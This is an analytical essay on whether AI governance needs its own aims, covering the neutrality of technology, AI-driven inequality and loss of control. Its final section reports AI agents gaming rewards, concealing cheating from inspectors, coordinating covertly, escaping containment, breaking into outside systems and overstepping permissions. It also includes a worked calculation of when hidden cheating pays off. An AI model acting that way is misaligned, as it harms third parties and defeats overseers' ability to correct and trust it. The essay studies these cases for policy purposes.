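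Feenberg arranges the theories on two axes, one from neutral to value-laden and the other from autonomous to humanly controlled. He calls technology autonomous when people cannot decide how it will develop next, whether or not a particular machine obeys its user. Companies might build perfectly obedient AI systems in a race that no government could slow, or a democracy might vote on every step of AI development and still end up with systems that ignore instructions. All four of his meanings of "neutral" presuppose that technology obeys its user, which is reasonable for hammers and steam turbines.

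### Four test cases

| | Does it carry no values? | Does it favour no group? | Does it do what its user directs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Knife** | Philosophers disagree | Very nearly | Yes |
| **Car-centred city** | Philosophers disagree | No, it favours people with cars | Yes, cars go where drivers steer them |
| **Hiring model** | Philosophers disagree | No, if it learned from biased decisions | Mostly |
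| **AI agent** | Philosophers disagree | Depends on its design and on who has access | In doubt, because it chooses its own steps |

Moral neutrality is a poor test for distinguishing AI from other technologies. If Pitt's argument works, it applies to every object, and if Feenberg's works, it applies to at least every technology that involved a design choice.

A knife is the best example for the view that technology is a neutral instrument. Some knives are ground on only one side, usually to suit right-handed people, but otherwise a knife serves a surgeon and a burglar equally well. It may slip, but it doesn't finish one task and start another on its own.

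A technology can do what its users want and still distribute its benefits unequally. In a car-centred city, every car may go exactly where its driver wants, but people without cars lose out. Jung, drawing on urban historians, describes how distances became too great to walk and public spaces became harder to reach. By 1923, traffic in some American cities was so bad that people discussed banning cars from downtown streets. Yet planners and politicians did not properly notice the continuing deprivation of the inner-city poor until the 1960s, when the highways and suburbs were already in place. Jung calls this path dependence, meaning that early choices make it harder to change course later. He also grants that the same development brought exceptional growth and social progress.

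The example fits Winner's thesis about favoured arrangements, since nobody had to intend the outcome. It also shows why Feenberg thinks the idea of "use" does not apply to choices this large. A resident whose nearest shop is five miles away does not use the city's layout in the sense that a driver uses a car.

Suppose an employer trains a model on ten years of its own hiring decisions and uses it to rank new applicants. If past managers marked people down for career gaps, the model will probably learn to do the same and put carers at a disadvantage, even if the present managers wish them well. An auditor could detect this by changing the gap in an application and running the model again. This test, which no one could run on Moses's bridges, weakens the claim that values leave no observable trace in an object. Pitt could still say that the auditor had found only a statistical pattern, and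 that the preference belonged to the managers.

The hiring model somewhat weakens the case for behavioural neutrality. The employer wanted the best applicants, but the model favoured those the employer's past managers would have liked, following a rule that no one wrote down. However, the model only ranks applicants, and a person decides what to do with the ranking.

An AI agent told to fill a job by Friday has to work out how, because the instruction settles very few of the steps. It might close applications early, or record a reference check as complete because the referee was slow to reply. The employer directed neither action and may have had good intentions. The IEET essay makes a similar point about weapons by contrasting a gun, which makes killing more likely, with an autonomous weapon, which can kill people by itself.

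Older machines also fail to do what their users want, as when brakes give out or software has bugs, and agents differ from them partly in degree, with autopilots and automated trading programs somewhere in between. But a fault usually makes a machine do its job badly or not at all, whereas an agent can work skilfully towards something nobody asked for and then build further steps on the result. This doesn't show that agents must be unreliable, and although real ones do sometimes depart from their instructions, people dispute how much that matters. Developers do, however, have to achieve and demonstrate an agent's obedience, which we can take for granted with a knife. When Jung calls such systems actors, he in effect compares them to employees and contractors, whom nobody regards as neutral instruments, rather than to tools.

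### From "not neutral" to "needs its own aims"

Even if AI is not neutral, it doesn't follow that governance needs aims about AI itself. Doors and bridges aren't neutral either, and no one proposes a national objective for doors. Some technologies did acquire aims of their own. Many governments have targets for reducing road deaths, for example, but they adopted them because cars killed large numbers of people, not merely because cars aren't neutral. Feenberg rejects neutrality as firmly as anyone discussed here, yet he recommends more democratic control over the design of technology in general.

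Someone who argues from the values in AI systems must therefore also argue that the public would reject those values, and that the usual ways of contesting them, such as equality law or elections, do not work well enough. This could happen with the hiring model if thousands of employers bought it, because they would all repeat one firm's old habits and a rejected applicant would have nowhere else to apply. Even then, the aim would be fair hiring, which people wanted long before AI.

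The distributional argument has the same difficulty. A wider income gap is bad whatever causes it, so a government can pursue equality in general and apply its rules to AI along with everything else. The argument supports a separate aim for AI only if we also assume that a government with general aims would miss AI's effects or notice them too late. The history of the car lends this assumption some support, since planners took about forty years to notice what was happening to the poor. But that history is a better reason to monitor a technology early than to judge policy by a separate standard, and it would apply to any technology that spreads as widely as the car did.

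Doubts about behavioural neutrality support governing AI by aims of its own more directly, because the worry is that AI systems may act outside human direction, and no one can state that without mentioning AI. The argument holds only if these departures are serious, people cannot readily correct them, and existing aims overlook them. A critic can also say that control matters only because it prevents deaths and losses, so the real aim is public safety. The best reply is practical. If some failures would be impossible to undo, counting the damage afterwards would be too late, so a government needs to judge itself by whether control is in place beforehand.

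Democracies keep armies for national defence, but they also treat civilian control of the armed forces as a separate aim, and they would regard a coup by a victorious army as a disaster. They have this separate aim because soldiers can act on their own and because an army that has seized power is very hard to remove. An AI booking agent can act on its own but does not pose the second problem. The comparison supports a separate aim of human control for AI systems that can act on their own and would be very hard to remove from power.

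## Inequality as a reason for aims specific to AI

Wider inequality is the more familiar of the two hazards used to argue for AI-specific aims. AI could plausibly make some people much richer than others, but it is harder to show that the remedy is an aim specific to AI.

### How the gap could widen

When booking software replaces a hospital's clerks, the software company and the hospital split the money that went on their wages. If this happens across a whole economy, the labour share falls. This is the percentage of output that workers receive as pay, and the rest goes to the owners of companies, machines and land. In *AI and the Economy*, Zeytoon-Nejad (2026) describes AI as "synthetic labor". A company owns it like a machine, but it does cognitive work that earlier machines didn't do, and its owner can copy it almost instantly.

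How much the owners of AI gain depends on competition. Zeytoon-Nejad points out that a model costs a lot to develop and very little to supply to one more user, and that data from those users can improve it. The company with the most customers may then have both the lowest costs and the best product. But if several companies train comparable models, they will undercut each other, and most of the gain will go to their customers. According to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in a November 2026 speech that AI might become "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity", much as the internet did, or that its gains might flow to the owners of a handful of winning companies.

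Early adoption could widen the gap further. Large companies usually have more data, money and engineers than small ones, so they can cut their costs first and take customers from slower rivals. The same could happen between countries. *Transformed by AI* (Jung and Srinivasa Desikan, 2024) cites an estimate by International Monetary Fund staff that AI could affect about 60% of jobs in advanced economies, because so many involve mainly cognitive tasks. Rich countries therefore have a lot to gain early on, though many of their workers could also face disruption. A poorer country whose people answer calls for foreign companies could lose that work without owning any of the AI that replaced it.

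The last step is from economic to political power. A company that earns a large part of a country's profits can pay for lobbying and campaigns, and a government that relies on the company's computing will hesitate to tax it. Zeytoon-Nejad expects dominant AI firms to have political influence, but the essay is theoretical and does not measure it. A government can usually reduce inequality through taxes, but political influence could let the people it would tax block those taxes.

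### A growth mission that succeeds

A hypothetical economy shows how a government could miss all this. The economy produces 100 units of output, and workers receive 60% of them. After AI spreads, it produces 110 units, and workers receive 50%.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Output** | 100 | 110 | +10 |
| **Labour share** | 60% | 50% | −10 points |
| **Total pay** | 60 | 55 | −5 |
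| **Owners' income** | 40 | 55 | +15 |

A mission to raise output by 10% has succeeded, but total pay has fallen by about 8% while owners' income has risen by more than a third. Total pay would have stayed at 60 if the labour share had fallen only to about 54.5%, which is 60 divided by 110.

The totals are enough to show that a growth target is a poor guide to whether most people are better off, although they leave out a lot of detail. Some workers may earn more than before and others nothing, and anyone with a pension fund is partly an owner.

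The remedy is simple in theory. If the government takes 10 units from the owners and gives them to the workers, the workers have 65 and the owners 45, so both groups have 5 units more than before AI. In practice, such a large tax might discourage some of the investment that raised output. Still, the government can calculate the transfer without knowing that AI caused the change.

### Experiments in which weaker workers gained most

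There is also good evidence that AI can narrow productivity gaps between workers. In a 2023 paper, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant to suggest replies during live chats. The company introduced it in stages, so the economists could compare agents who had it with those still waiting. Agents with access resolved 14% more problems per hour on average. The gain was 34% for novices and the least skilled, and close to zero for the most experienced, probably because the assistant had learned from the best agents' conversations and passed their habits on to everyone else.

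In the same year, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang ran a randomised experiment in which 453 college-educated professionals wrote press releases, short reports and similar documents. Those with access to ChatGPT took 40% less time, and graders rated their work 18% higher. The gap between weak and strong writers also narrowed.

The third well-known experiment involved 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. According to Jung and Srinivasa Desikan, those who used GPT-4 completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced answers of 40% higher quality. Consultants who had scored below average beforehand improved by 43%, against 17% for those above average. But consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer on a task that the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 was bad at it.

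In a later study, Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser and found no effect on average. Owners whose businesses were already doing well gained about 15%, while struggling owners did about 8% worse, apparently because they asked for help with harder problems. AI seems to help weaker workers most when the task is well defined and the AI is reliably good at it. When people have to choose the problem and judge the advice, those who already have good judgement may gain more.

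All these experiments measured how well people did work they already had. An employer whose trainees start to perform like experienced staff can get more out of each trainee, but can also hire fewer of them.

### The range of IPPR's scenarios

Jung and Srinivasa Desikan built their scenarios for Britain around this choice. They examined 22,000 tasks and counted a task as "exposed" if AI could help a person do it at least 50% faster. By that test, 11% of tasks were exposed to the AI of early 2024, and 59% to "integrated" AI, which can use a company's own data and carry out steps such as placing orders. The figures below come from IPPR's *Up to 8 million UK jobs at risk from AI* (2024).

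| Scenario | Existing AI: jobs lost | Existing AI: yearly gain in GDP | Integrated AI: jobs lost | Integrated AI: yearly gain in GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Full displacement** | 1.5 million | None | 7.9 million | None |
| **Central** | 545,000 | £64 billion | 4.4 million | £144 billion |
| **Full augmentation** | None | £92 billion | None | £306 billion |

Every scenario assumes that employers use AI wherever they can. In the central scenario, jobs with more than 40% of their tasks exposed to AI disappear, while the rest become more productive. Under full displacement, companies produce exactly as much as before with fewer people, and those who lose their jobs find no others. Under full augmentation, everyone stays in work and customers buy all the extra output.

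The worst case assumes that AI brings no GDP gain; this is not a result of the modelling. Fortune (2024) reported that the researchers estimated AI would destroy 8 million jobs with no economic gains unless policy changed. IPPR had encouraged this reading by calling the worst case "a real possibility" if the government did nothing. But in the full paper, Jung and Srinivasa Desikan call it "extreme, merely for illustrative purposes" and say that none of the scenarios are predictions. The British government dismissed the research as "hugely speculative", which is fair if we treat the 8 million as a forecast.

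The paper acknowledges that its best case may not hold, because a copywriter with AI might write 30% more, but clients may not want 30% more copy. It finds that the same technology, with the same tasks exposed, could eliminate no jobs or nearly 8 million, depending on how employers use it and how much more their customers want to buy.

The scenarios also cover little about inequality between workers and owners. Under full displacement, the remaining staff could in principle receive the wages of those who left. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan note that all the gains might just as well go to profits.

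### What has happened so far

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from the United States. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used monthly records from ADP, the country's largest payroll software provider, to compare occupations more and less exposed to AI. Smith (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, reports the results of that study's August 2026 revision, which includes data through June 2026.

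They find no economy-wide job loss that they can associate with AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in highly exposed occupations is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. A year earlier, the gap was 15%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employers seem to be hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them, mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Base pay has hardly changed.

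Brynjolfsson and his co-authors conclude that they can't yet say how much of the gap AI has caused. The gap remains when they leave out technology firms or allow for the rise in interest rates. However, it shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in their sample than in national surveys. Some of it also appeared before generative AI was in wide use. *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect* (Hale, 2026) describes another report, which found that AI was not the main or only cause of graduate unemployment.

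French data look similar. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 article for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reports that since late 2022 permanent hires of young people have fallen more sharply in occupations exposed to AI. Departures have fallen too, and companies that use AI intensively do not differ significantly from others in total employment.

If these patterns are due to AI, the people who lose out early are those who never got a first job. The experiments on novices could not have detected them, and a government that counts redundancies would miss them too.

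The evidence on pay as a whole is more dramatic but harder to attribute to AI. The American labour share was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) series began in 1947, and real hourly pay was 0.1% lower than a year before. These numbers look rather like the invented economy. But a chart in Phillips's *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) shows the labour share at 66.2% in late 1960 and mostly between 54% and 57% since 2010, so most of the fall came before ChatGPT existed. GDN Online attributes the long decline to causes such as weaker unions and globalisation. Economists disagree about how much of it reflects automation and how much merely reflects changes in how businesses record income, according to International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026).

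There is less evidence on market concentration. According to IANS's *US* (2026), Barr said in his November speech that competition among AI companies had so far kept access relatively broad. He was more worried about the future, because some researchers think AI shares the features that made earlier high-tech markets concentrated. Even when millions of people can use a cheap product, a few shareholders can collect the profits, although strong price competition would limit those profits.

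### Acemoglu on the direction of AI

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, argues in *AI's biggest secret* (Prospect, 2025) that AI's direction is a choice, and that a small group of companies is making it badly. He thinks discussions like this one too often treat AI's effects as something to wait for.

The choice that matters most for inequality is whether to automate tasks that people already do or to create new tasks and abilities for them. Acemoglu says that earlier digital technology mostly automated office and factory work, which raised profits, inequality and, to some degree, productivity. In periods when new technology created new tasks for workers, productivity grew faster and wages were more likely to grow with it. For instance, an electrician with an AI system that diagnoses unusual faults could take on jobs that used to need a specialist.

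Acemoglu thinks companies prefer automation anyway partly for commercial reasons. They know how to make money from automation and advertising, but are less sure how to sell tools that make workers more capable. They also collect people's data without paying for it. The American tax system also encourages automation by taxing income from capital more lightly than income from labour. Managers in conflict with their staff would also like to depend on them less. As a result, companies may automate even when they gain little productivity from it. Acemoglu adds an ideological cause, a belief that machines should surpass people, which he suspects is often a cover for a few people's ambition to dominate the rest.

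Acemoglu makes a strong case that taxes and prices influence what companies build. He is less convincing when he argues that AI that is good for workers will come mainly from specialised models, because general-purpose models have since improved in many fields. It may also be hard to tell in advance whether a company's AI will help workers or replace them. The same AI assistant can help a junior lawyer take on more cases or lead her firm not to hire another.

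His "pro-worker AI" is mostly a means to shared prosperity, which is a general aim rather than one about AI itself. Two of his main remedies, a tax on digital advertising and a fairer balance between taxes on capital and labour, would apply even to companies that use no AI. If companies used AI only to automate, yet everyone's wages rose and inequality fell, his economic objection would disappear. His political objection would remain, because he also thinks it undemocratic for machines, or the few people who control them, to take over decisions from the public.

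### Whether this inequality is new

Earlier technologies widened inequality too. Before the late eighteenth century, British women did much of the country's textile work at home. Mechanisation moved it into factories, where there were fewer jobs and social norms kept many women out. Women's share of employment did not return to its earlier peak until the 1980s, according to research that Jung and Srinivasa Desikan cite. They also cite an estimate by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo that automation accounts for 50% to 70% of the changes in the American wage structure between 1980 and 2016, a period almost entirely before generative AI.

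The hazard therefore meets one part of the test, since it can arise whatever goal people use AI for, but it seems common to labour-saving technology in general. Governments already pursue the relevant aims through income taxes, minimum wages, unemployment benefits and competition law. These policies have a poor recent record, given how far the labour share has fallen, but that is a reason to strengthen them.

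Three replies try to show that AI is different enough for this not to be sufficient.

Jung and Srinivasa Desikan point out that earlier waves of automation took several decades, so few weavers had to retrain. Their children went into other work instead. If AI removes a similar number of jobs in ten years, workers themselves will have to change occupation mid-career, and policy may arrive too late. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan expect seven of their nine proposed policies to take effect only in the medium or long term.

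So far, the data show a gap among the young growing by a few points a year, but no general loss of jobs. People who regard AI as a normal technology, such as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expect its economic effects to take decades. Even if they are wrong, speed is mainly a reason to prepare early. A government could pass a law now that automatically extends unemployment benefits and retraining grants when job losses in any occupation exceed some threshold, whether AI, trade or a pandemic caused them.

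AI could affect many occupations at once, leaving displaced workers with fewer jobs to move into. A typist who lost her job to the word processor could become a receptionist, but that would be harder if AI could do much of both jobs. IPPR's *Revealed* (2025) estimates that generative AI could transform up to 70% of tasks in the knowledge economy. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan also estimated where displaced workers might move in their central scenario, by matching jobs with similar tasks and seniority. Some basic administrative occupations would receive newcomers equal to more than 75% of their existing workforce, and some hospitality jobs about 50%. Unless demand for those jobs grew, their pay would fall, so AI could hurt people whose own work it cannot do.

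The usual answer is that technology creates jobs nobody foresaw. The labour economist David Autor and colleagues found that around 60% of American jobs today did not exist in 1940. Autor expects AI to create new jobs too, and compares it to a calculator or a chainsaw, which need someone skilled to use them. The comparison is weaker for AI agents because they choose their own steps. But the breadth of AI's effects alone changes the size of the problem more than its kind, and a large fall in wages would still be a failure of ordinary employment policy.

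**Bargaining power.** A worker can ask for more pay because her employer would be worse off without her. If an AI system could do her job equally well for £5 an hour, her employer would have little reason to pay her more than that, and a strike would achieve little. New kinds of jobs would not help much if AI could do those too. Governments would also lose revenue from taxes on pay just as more people needed support.

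This reply is more fundamental than the other two because it concerns who can demand a remedy. Workers won many of their protections partly by threatening to stop work, and a population that nobody needs to employ would have to rely on votes alone. But the reply holds only if AI can do most work, including new work, at low cost. In the American payroll data, employment of experienced workers is flat or rising in occupations where AI complements them. Their bargaining position has still worsened markedly over the past five years, as Phillips reports, but unions had been losing strength for decades before that.

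### An aim for incomes or an aim for AI

If a government accepted all three replies and adopted the aim that AI must not widen inequality, it would have to separate AI's effect on incomes from the effects of trade, interest rates and everything else to know whether it had succeeded. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors have millions of payroll records and cannot do this with confidence even for one age group. If the labour share fell, a minister could easily claim that something other than AI was the cause. Targets for growth in total pay, or for the share of income received by the poorest half of households, would be more useful because a minister could not escape them by disputing the cause.

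A general aim also treats people more fairly. A clerk who loses her job to AI is no worse off than one whose job moves abroad, and it is hard to see why only the first should be entitled to help.

Governments may still need rules and programmes that apply to AI. Powell and Jung recommend incentives for employers to augment workers instead of replacing them, and public funds that would hold stakes in AI and share any windfall. In an earlier paper, IPPR suggested reserving parts of some tasks for people, such as telling patients their diagnosis. The objective of these AI policies is a fair distribution of income.

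Neglect remains a real danger. Powell and Jung say that European efforts to redistribute AI's benefits have been "lacking entirely". But Reuters reports that a backlash against the rapid AI build-out partly decided the American midterm elections in November 2026, and the Federal Reserve has set up a task force on AI's economic effects. Politicians have evidently started to pay attention even without an official aim for AI. They need better figures, particularly on first jobs, which is a reason to monitor AI closely under an aim that covers everyone's income.

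The argument from political power is the exception. Many democracies give special attention to who owns newspapers and broadcasters, and British ministers can intervene in a media merger to protect a plurality of owners even if the merger would not raise prices. Democracies do this because whoever controls the news can influence the elections meant to hold them in check. A similar concern would apply if a few companies controlled AI systems that did most of a country's work and advised most of its officials. A government could then reasonably aim to prevent so few companies from controlling the most capable AI, and it could fail at this even if taxes had made incomes equal. This aim would be specific to AI, but its purpose would be to limit power, and evidence on wages and jobs cannot establish whether it is needed.

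## Loss of control as a reason for aims specific to AI

Loss of control is the strongest candidate for a hazard that needs its own aim, as long as it is serious and existing aims don't already cover it. This is because the AI system itself works against the purpose people gave it, whereas inequality can widen even when every system does exactly what its owner asks.

### How a system comes to work against its purpose

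Developers shape much of an AI agent's behaviour by reinforcement learning rather than writing it line by line. The system attempts a task many times, a program or a person scores each attempt, and training makes whatever behaviour led to high scores more likely. The score is a proxy for what the developer wants and rarely matches it exactly.

Suppose a company trains the hospital's booking agent this way and scores it on how many days it cuts from the average recorded wait. The agent could find unused appointments, which would cut the recorded wait by 5 days and let patients see a doctor 5 days sooner. It could also cut the recorded wait by 20 days by marking everyone who is slow to reply as having declined treatment, but those patients would get no treatment. The scoring program reads only the list, so this trick would score 20 instead of 5. If the agent hits on the trick during training,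 the training reinforces it.

In an early example of what researchers call reward hacking, a program playing a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the course.

A more capable agent can search through more options, so it is more likely than a weak one to find an option that scores well for the wrong reason. Skill normally makes a tool more useful, but in this case it can make the outcome worse.

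The obvious remedy is to inspect the agent's work and penalise cheating. Suppose inspectors catch the trick in a fraction *q* of cases, and the agent then scores −30 instead of 20. Cheating scores 20(1 − *q*) − 30*q* on average, or 20 − 50*q*, while honest work scores 5. Cheating therefore scores higher whenever inspectors catch fewer than 30% of cases. Inspectors may easily catch more than that with a clumsy agent. But if a more skilled agent hides the trick well enough to push the detection rate below 30%, the training rewards the hiding as well as the cheating. Access to the hospital's systems also makes correction harder, because an agent that can edit the logs can delete the record an inspector would need.

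An AI system could escape human control without being conscious or malicious. Pursuing a goal, in this sense, only means that the system keeps finding ways around obstacles to a result. Loss of control is not inevitable, because developers can improve how they score and inspect these systems.

The most disputable step is from cheating at one task to misbehaving more widely. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes an experiment, published in November 2025, in which the AI company Anthropic trained a model on real coding tasks where it could cheat. The model also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, without being trained to do so. The researchers had deliberately told the model how to cheat, so the result shows that cheating can lead to other misbehaviour, but not how often it does in normal training.

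### Malfunction, gaming and sustained action

A booking agent that sends a letter to the wrong patient has malfunctioned, and someone can correct the address without the agent resisting. An agent that marks patients who are slow to reply as having declined treatment is gaming its task, because it is working skilfully towards a better score instead of the intended result. Once somebody notices, the developer can usually fix this by changing how the agent is scored.

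Sustained action outside human direction is a more extreme loss of control, in which a system works over many steps towards something nobody asked for and gets around the measures people use to stop it. Anthropic uses the term "agentic misalignment" for a model pursuing its own motivation against a user's instructions, for instance by protecting another model or steering a human colleague. Much of the evidence for this comes from scenarios that researchers invented, including one in which models resorted to blackmail. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests.

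The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which a group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published in February, defines loss of control more narrowly, as AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". It found that current systems lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. It also found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which could let dangerous capabilities go unnoticed. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which makes no specific policy recommendations, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. Its assessment predates that summer's incidents.

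### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious of these began inside OpenAI. In May and June 2026, the company was training several research models that it did not intend to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were supposed to work alone and offline found ways to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. A team at the company saw signs of both in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know about the message board or what it meant. Their repairs happened to erase the board, but the agents had built another by 8 July.

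The agents were taking a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym, in which a model has to break into software and retrieve a secret text. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. Agents that were stuck looked for answers elsewhere. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They then gained full control of a cluster of research computers on OpenAI's own network.

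Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company connected the two events a day later.

OpenAI's findings fit the mechanism closely. Complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and the training had reinforced it. Most of the agents had obtained the secret text by cheating days before they stopped. They continued because they had read, in a document they found online, that the published version of the test also checks how a solver got the answer. OpenAI's version lacked this check, so the further attacks did not improve their scores.

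Some of the agents declined to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical" in its written reasoning. Another objected that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, but went ahead after a fellow agent posted "GO", an instruction no human had given.

The agents ran without many of the safeguards that OpenAI builds into its products. When the company later tested a model with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. These are the company's own estimates, made with hindsight. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a separate investigation on the same day.

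### The pauses and the other incidents

In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company also moved resources towards safety. Members of Congress demanded urgent action, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #79*, and a Senate investigation followed.

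On 20 September, another of OpenAI's research models got out of a restricted training environment and contacted an outside chatbot while trying to answer a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It planned to resume after validating its fixes and doing more adversarial testing (deliberately trying to defeat the safeguards). It also decided to train a replacement for the escaped model from a fresh start.

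OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any such training run. By November, the company was training its most advanced models without live internet access. It had also built a central system that can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

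Anthropic also had four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests. The testers had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and Claude used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

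In July, Anthropic described the cases it then knew of as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. It retracted that description in September, after researchers reran the Mythos 5 case from various points with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model mostly carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no coordination between agents, no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight.

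Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, covers milder behaviour on real websites, some of which belong to American government agencies. For example, Claude submitted sensitive forms that it should have left alone and accessed data restricted by a fee or an access token. Anthropic considers the impact minimal. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes one case from 18 July, when a small model was inventing and performing example tasks on random web pages. It filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The site marked the tip as spam, and the police learned its source only in October.

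Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. The company is changing its training and has suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

Most of the October cases look like gaming or minor overreach. The July attack comes closest to sustained action outside human direction, since the agents kept it up for eleven days and rebuilt what OpenAI's repairs had removed. But it falls short of the International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, because OpenAI could stop the agents once it understood what they were doing.

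### How often agents cheat

A list of incidents is weak evidence of how common such behaviour is. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no case as severe as the original four, though only 9.2 million showed enough sign of internet access to warrant a closer look.

The best comparison of cheating in general is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It classifies reward hacking under loss of control and gives each model's average rate across 25 scenarios. The scenarios use 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using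 and did not report it.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. This wide range suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating. But if even the lowest rate held in everyday use, the model would still cheat in 8,000 of every million tasks.

The company with the worst incident also has the model with the best score. Gray Swan's scores come from released models doing ordinary tasks, whereas the model mainly responsible for the July incident was unreleased and used an enormous amount of reasoning on tasks that may have had no solution. A low rate of cheating on ordinary work does not show how a model will behave under those conditions. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on hacking tasks. All five cheated,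 and most would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

### What a hospital or bank regulator would see

The argument for AI-specific aims also depends on the premise that agencies with other missions will miss the hazard. Suppose that 1,000 hospitals, banks and tax offices use agents built on the same model. Each gives its agents 10,000 tasks a month, and once in every 100,000 tasks the model conceals a step that failed. A single hospital will have about one such case every ten months and, if it notices, will probably dismiss it as a glitch. The 1,000 organisations together will have about 100 cases a month. The health regulator may receive a few scattered reports and the bank regulator a few more, but neither has a reason to connect them or to examine the training that caused the fault. A hospital that changes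 supplier may buy another product built on the same model.

Other shared technologies have faults too. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted hospitals, banks and airlines on the same day. Those crashes were obvious, whereas a model that conceals failed steps gives no such sign of a fault.

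Sector regulators can also look beyond their own sector. Since 2025, European financial supervisors have had powers to oversee technology suppliers that are critical to banks, and they could use these powers to oversee an AI company. If regulators also pooled their incident reports, they would probably spot the pattern in the example. A government could arrange this without adopting any aim about AI, so the way shared faults add up is a stronger reason for better reporting than for a new aim.

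Pooling would not have helped with the worst incidents of 2026, because they happened before the models reached any hospital or bank. The main model in the Hugging Face attack had no customers. In June, an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian portal for Medicare statistics, and the authorities heard about it only in September, according to TechSpot. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed individual patients' records. Australian health officials could have met all their targets in those months without learning of the incident, and in Philadelphia the police's own system recorded only spam.

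The public bodies in these cases were poorly placed to see the hazard, and the companies that ran the agents were much better placed, which is good evidence for the premise. It is less clear that governments neglect hazards outside their missions, since the Senate investigated and Anthropic briefed the White House. Official attention is uneven, however. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* notes that South Korea's AI safety institute includes loss of control in its mandate, while its American counterpart focuses mainly on risks such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

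### Whether cybersecurity or product safety already covers it

McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, sees the July break-in as a failure of containment and thinks the fundamentals cybersecurity has relied on for three decades still determine how such cases turn out. Anthropic partly agrees, believing that its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. If so, governments could deal with the hazard under their existing cybersecurity aims.

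But agents can also act against their purpose without breaking into anything. The agent that deleted another team's file seems not to have needed a stolen password, and a booking agent wouldn't need one to mark patients as having declined treatment, so both agents could pass a security audit.

Containment also becomes less reliable as models improve. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, describes the first model the company rates as critical for cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws and develop attacks on many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Security teams usually can't change their attackers, but a developer can change how it trains a potential attacker that it made itself. Since July, OpenAI has expanded its use of training that rewards models for recognising broken tasks and stopping safely, which goes well beyond securing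 a network. Its policy paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* likewise separates cyber defence from holding AI companies accountable and pacing development.

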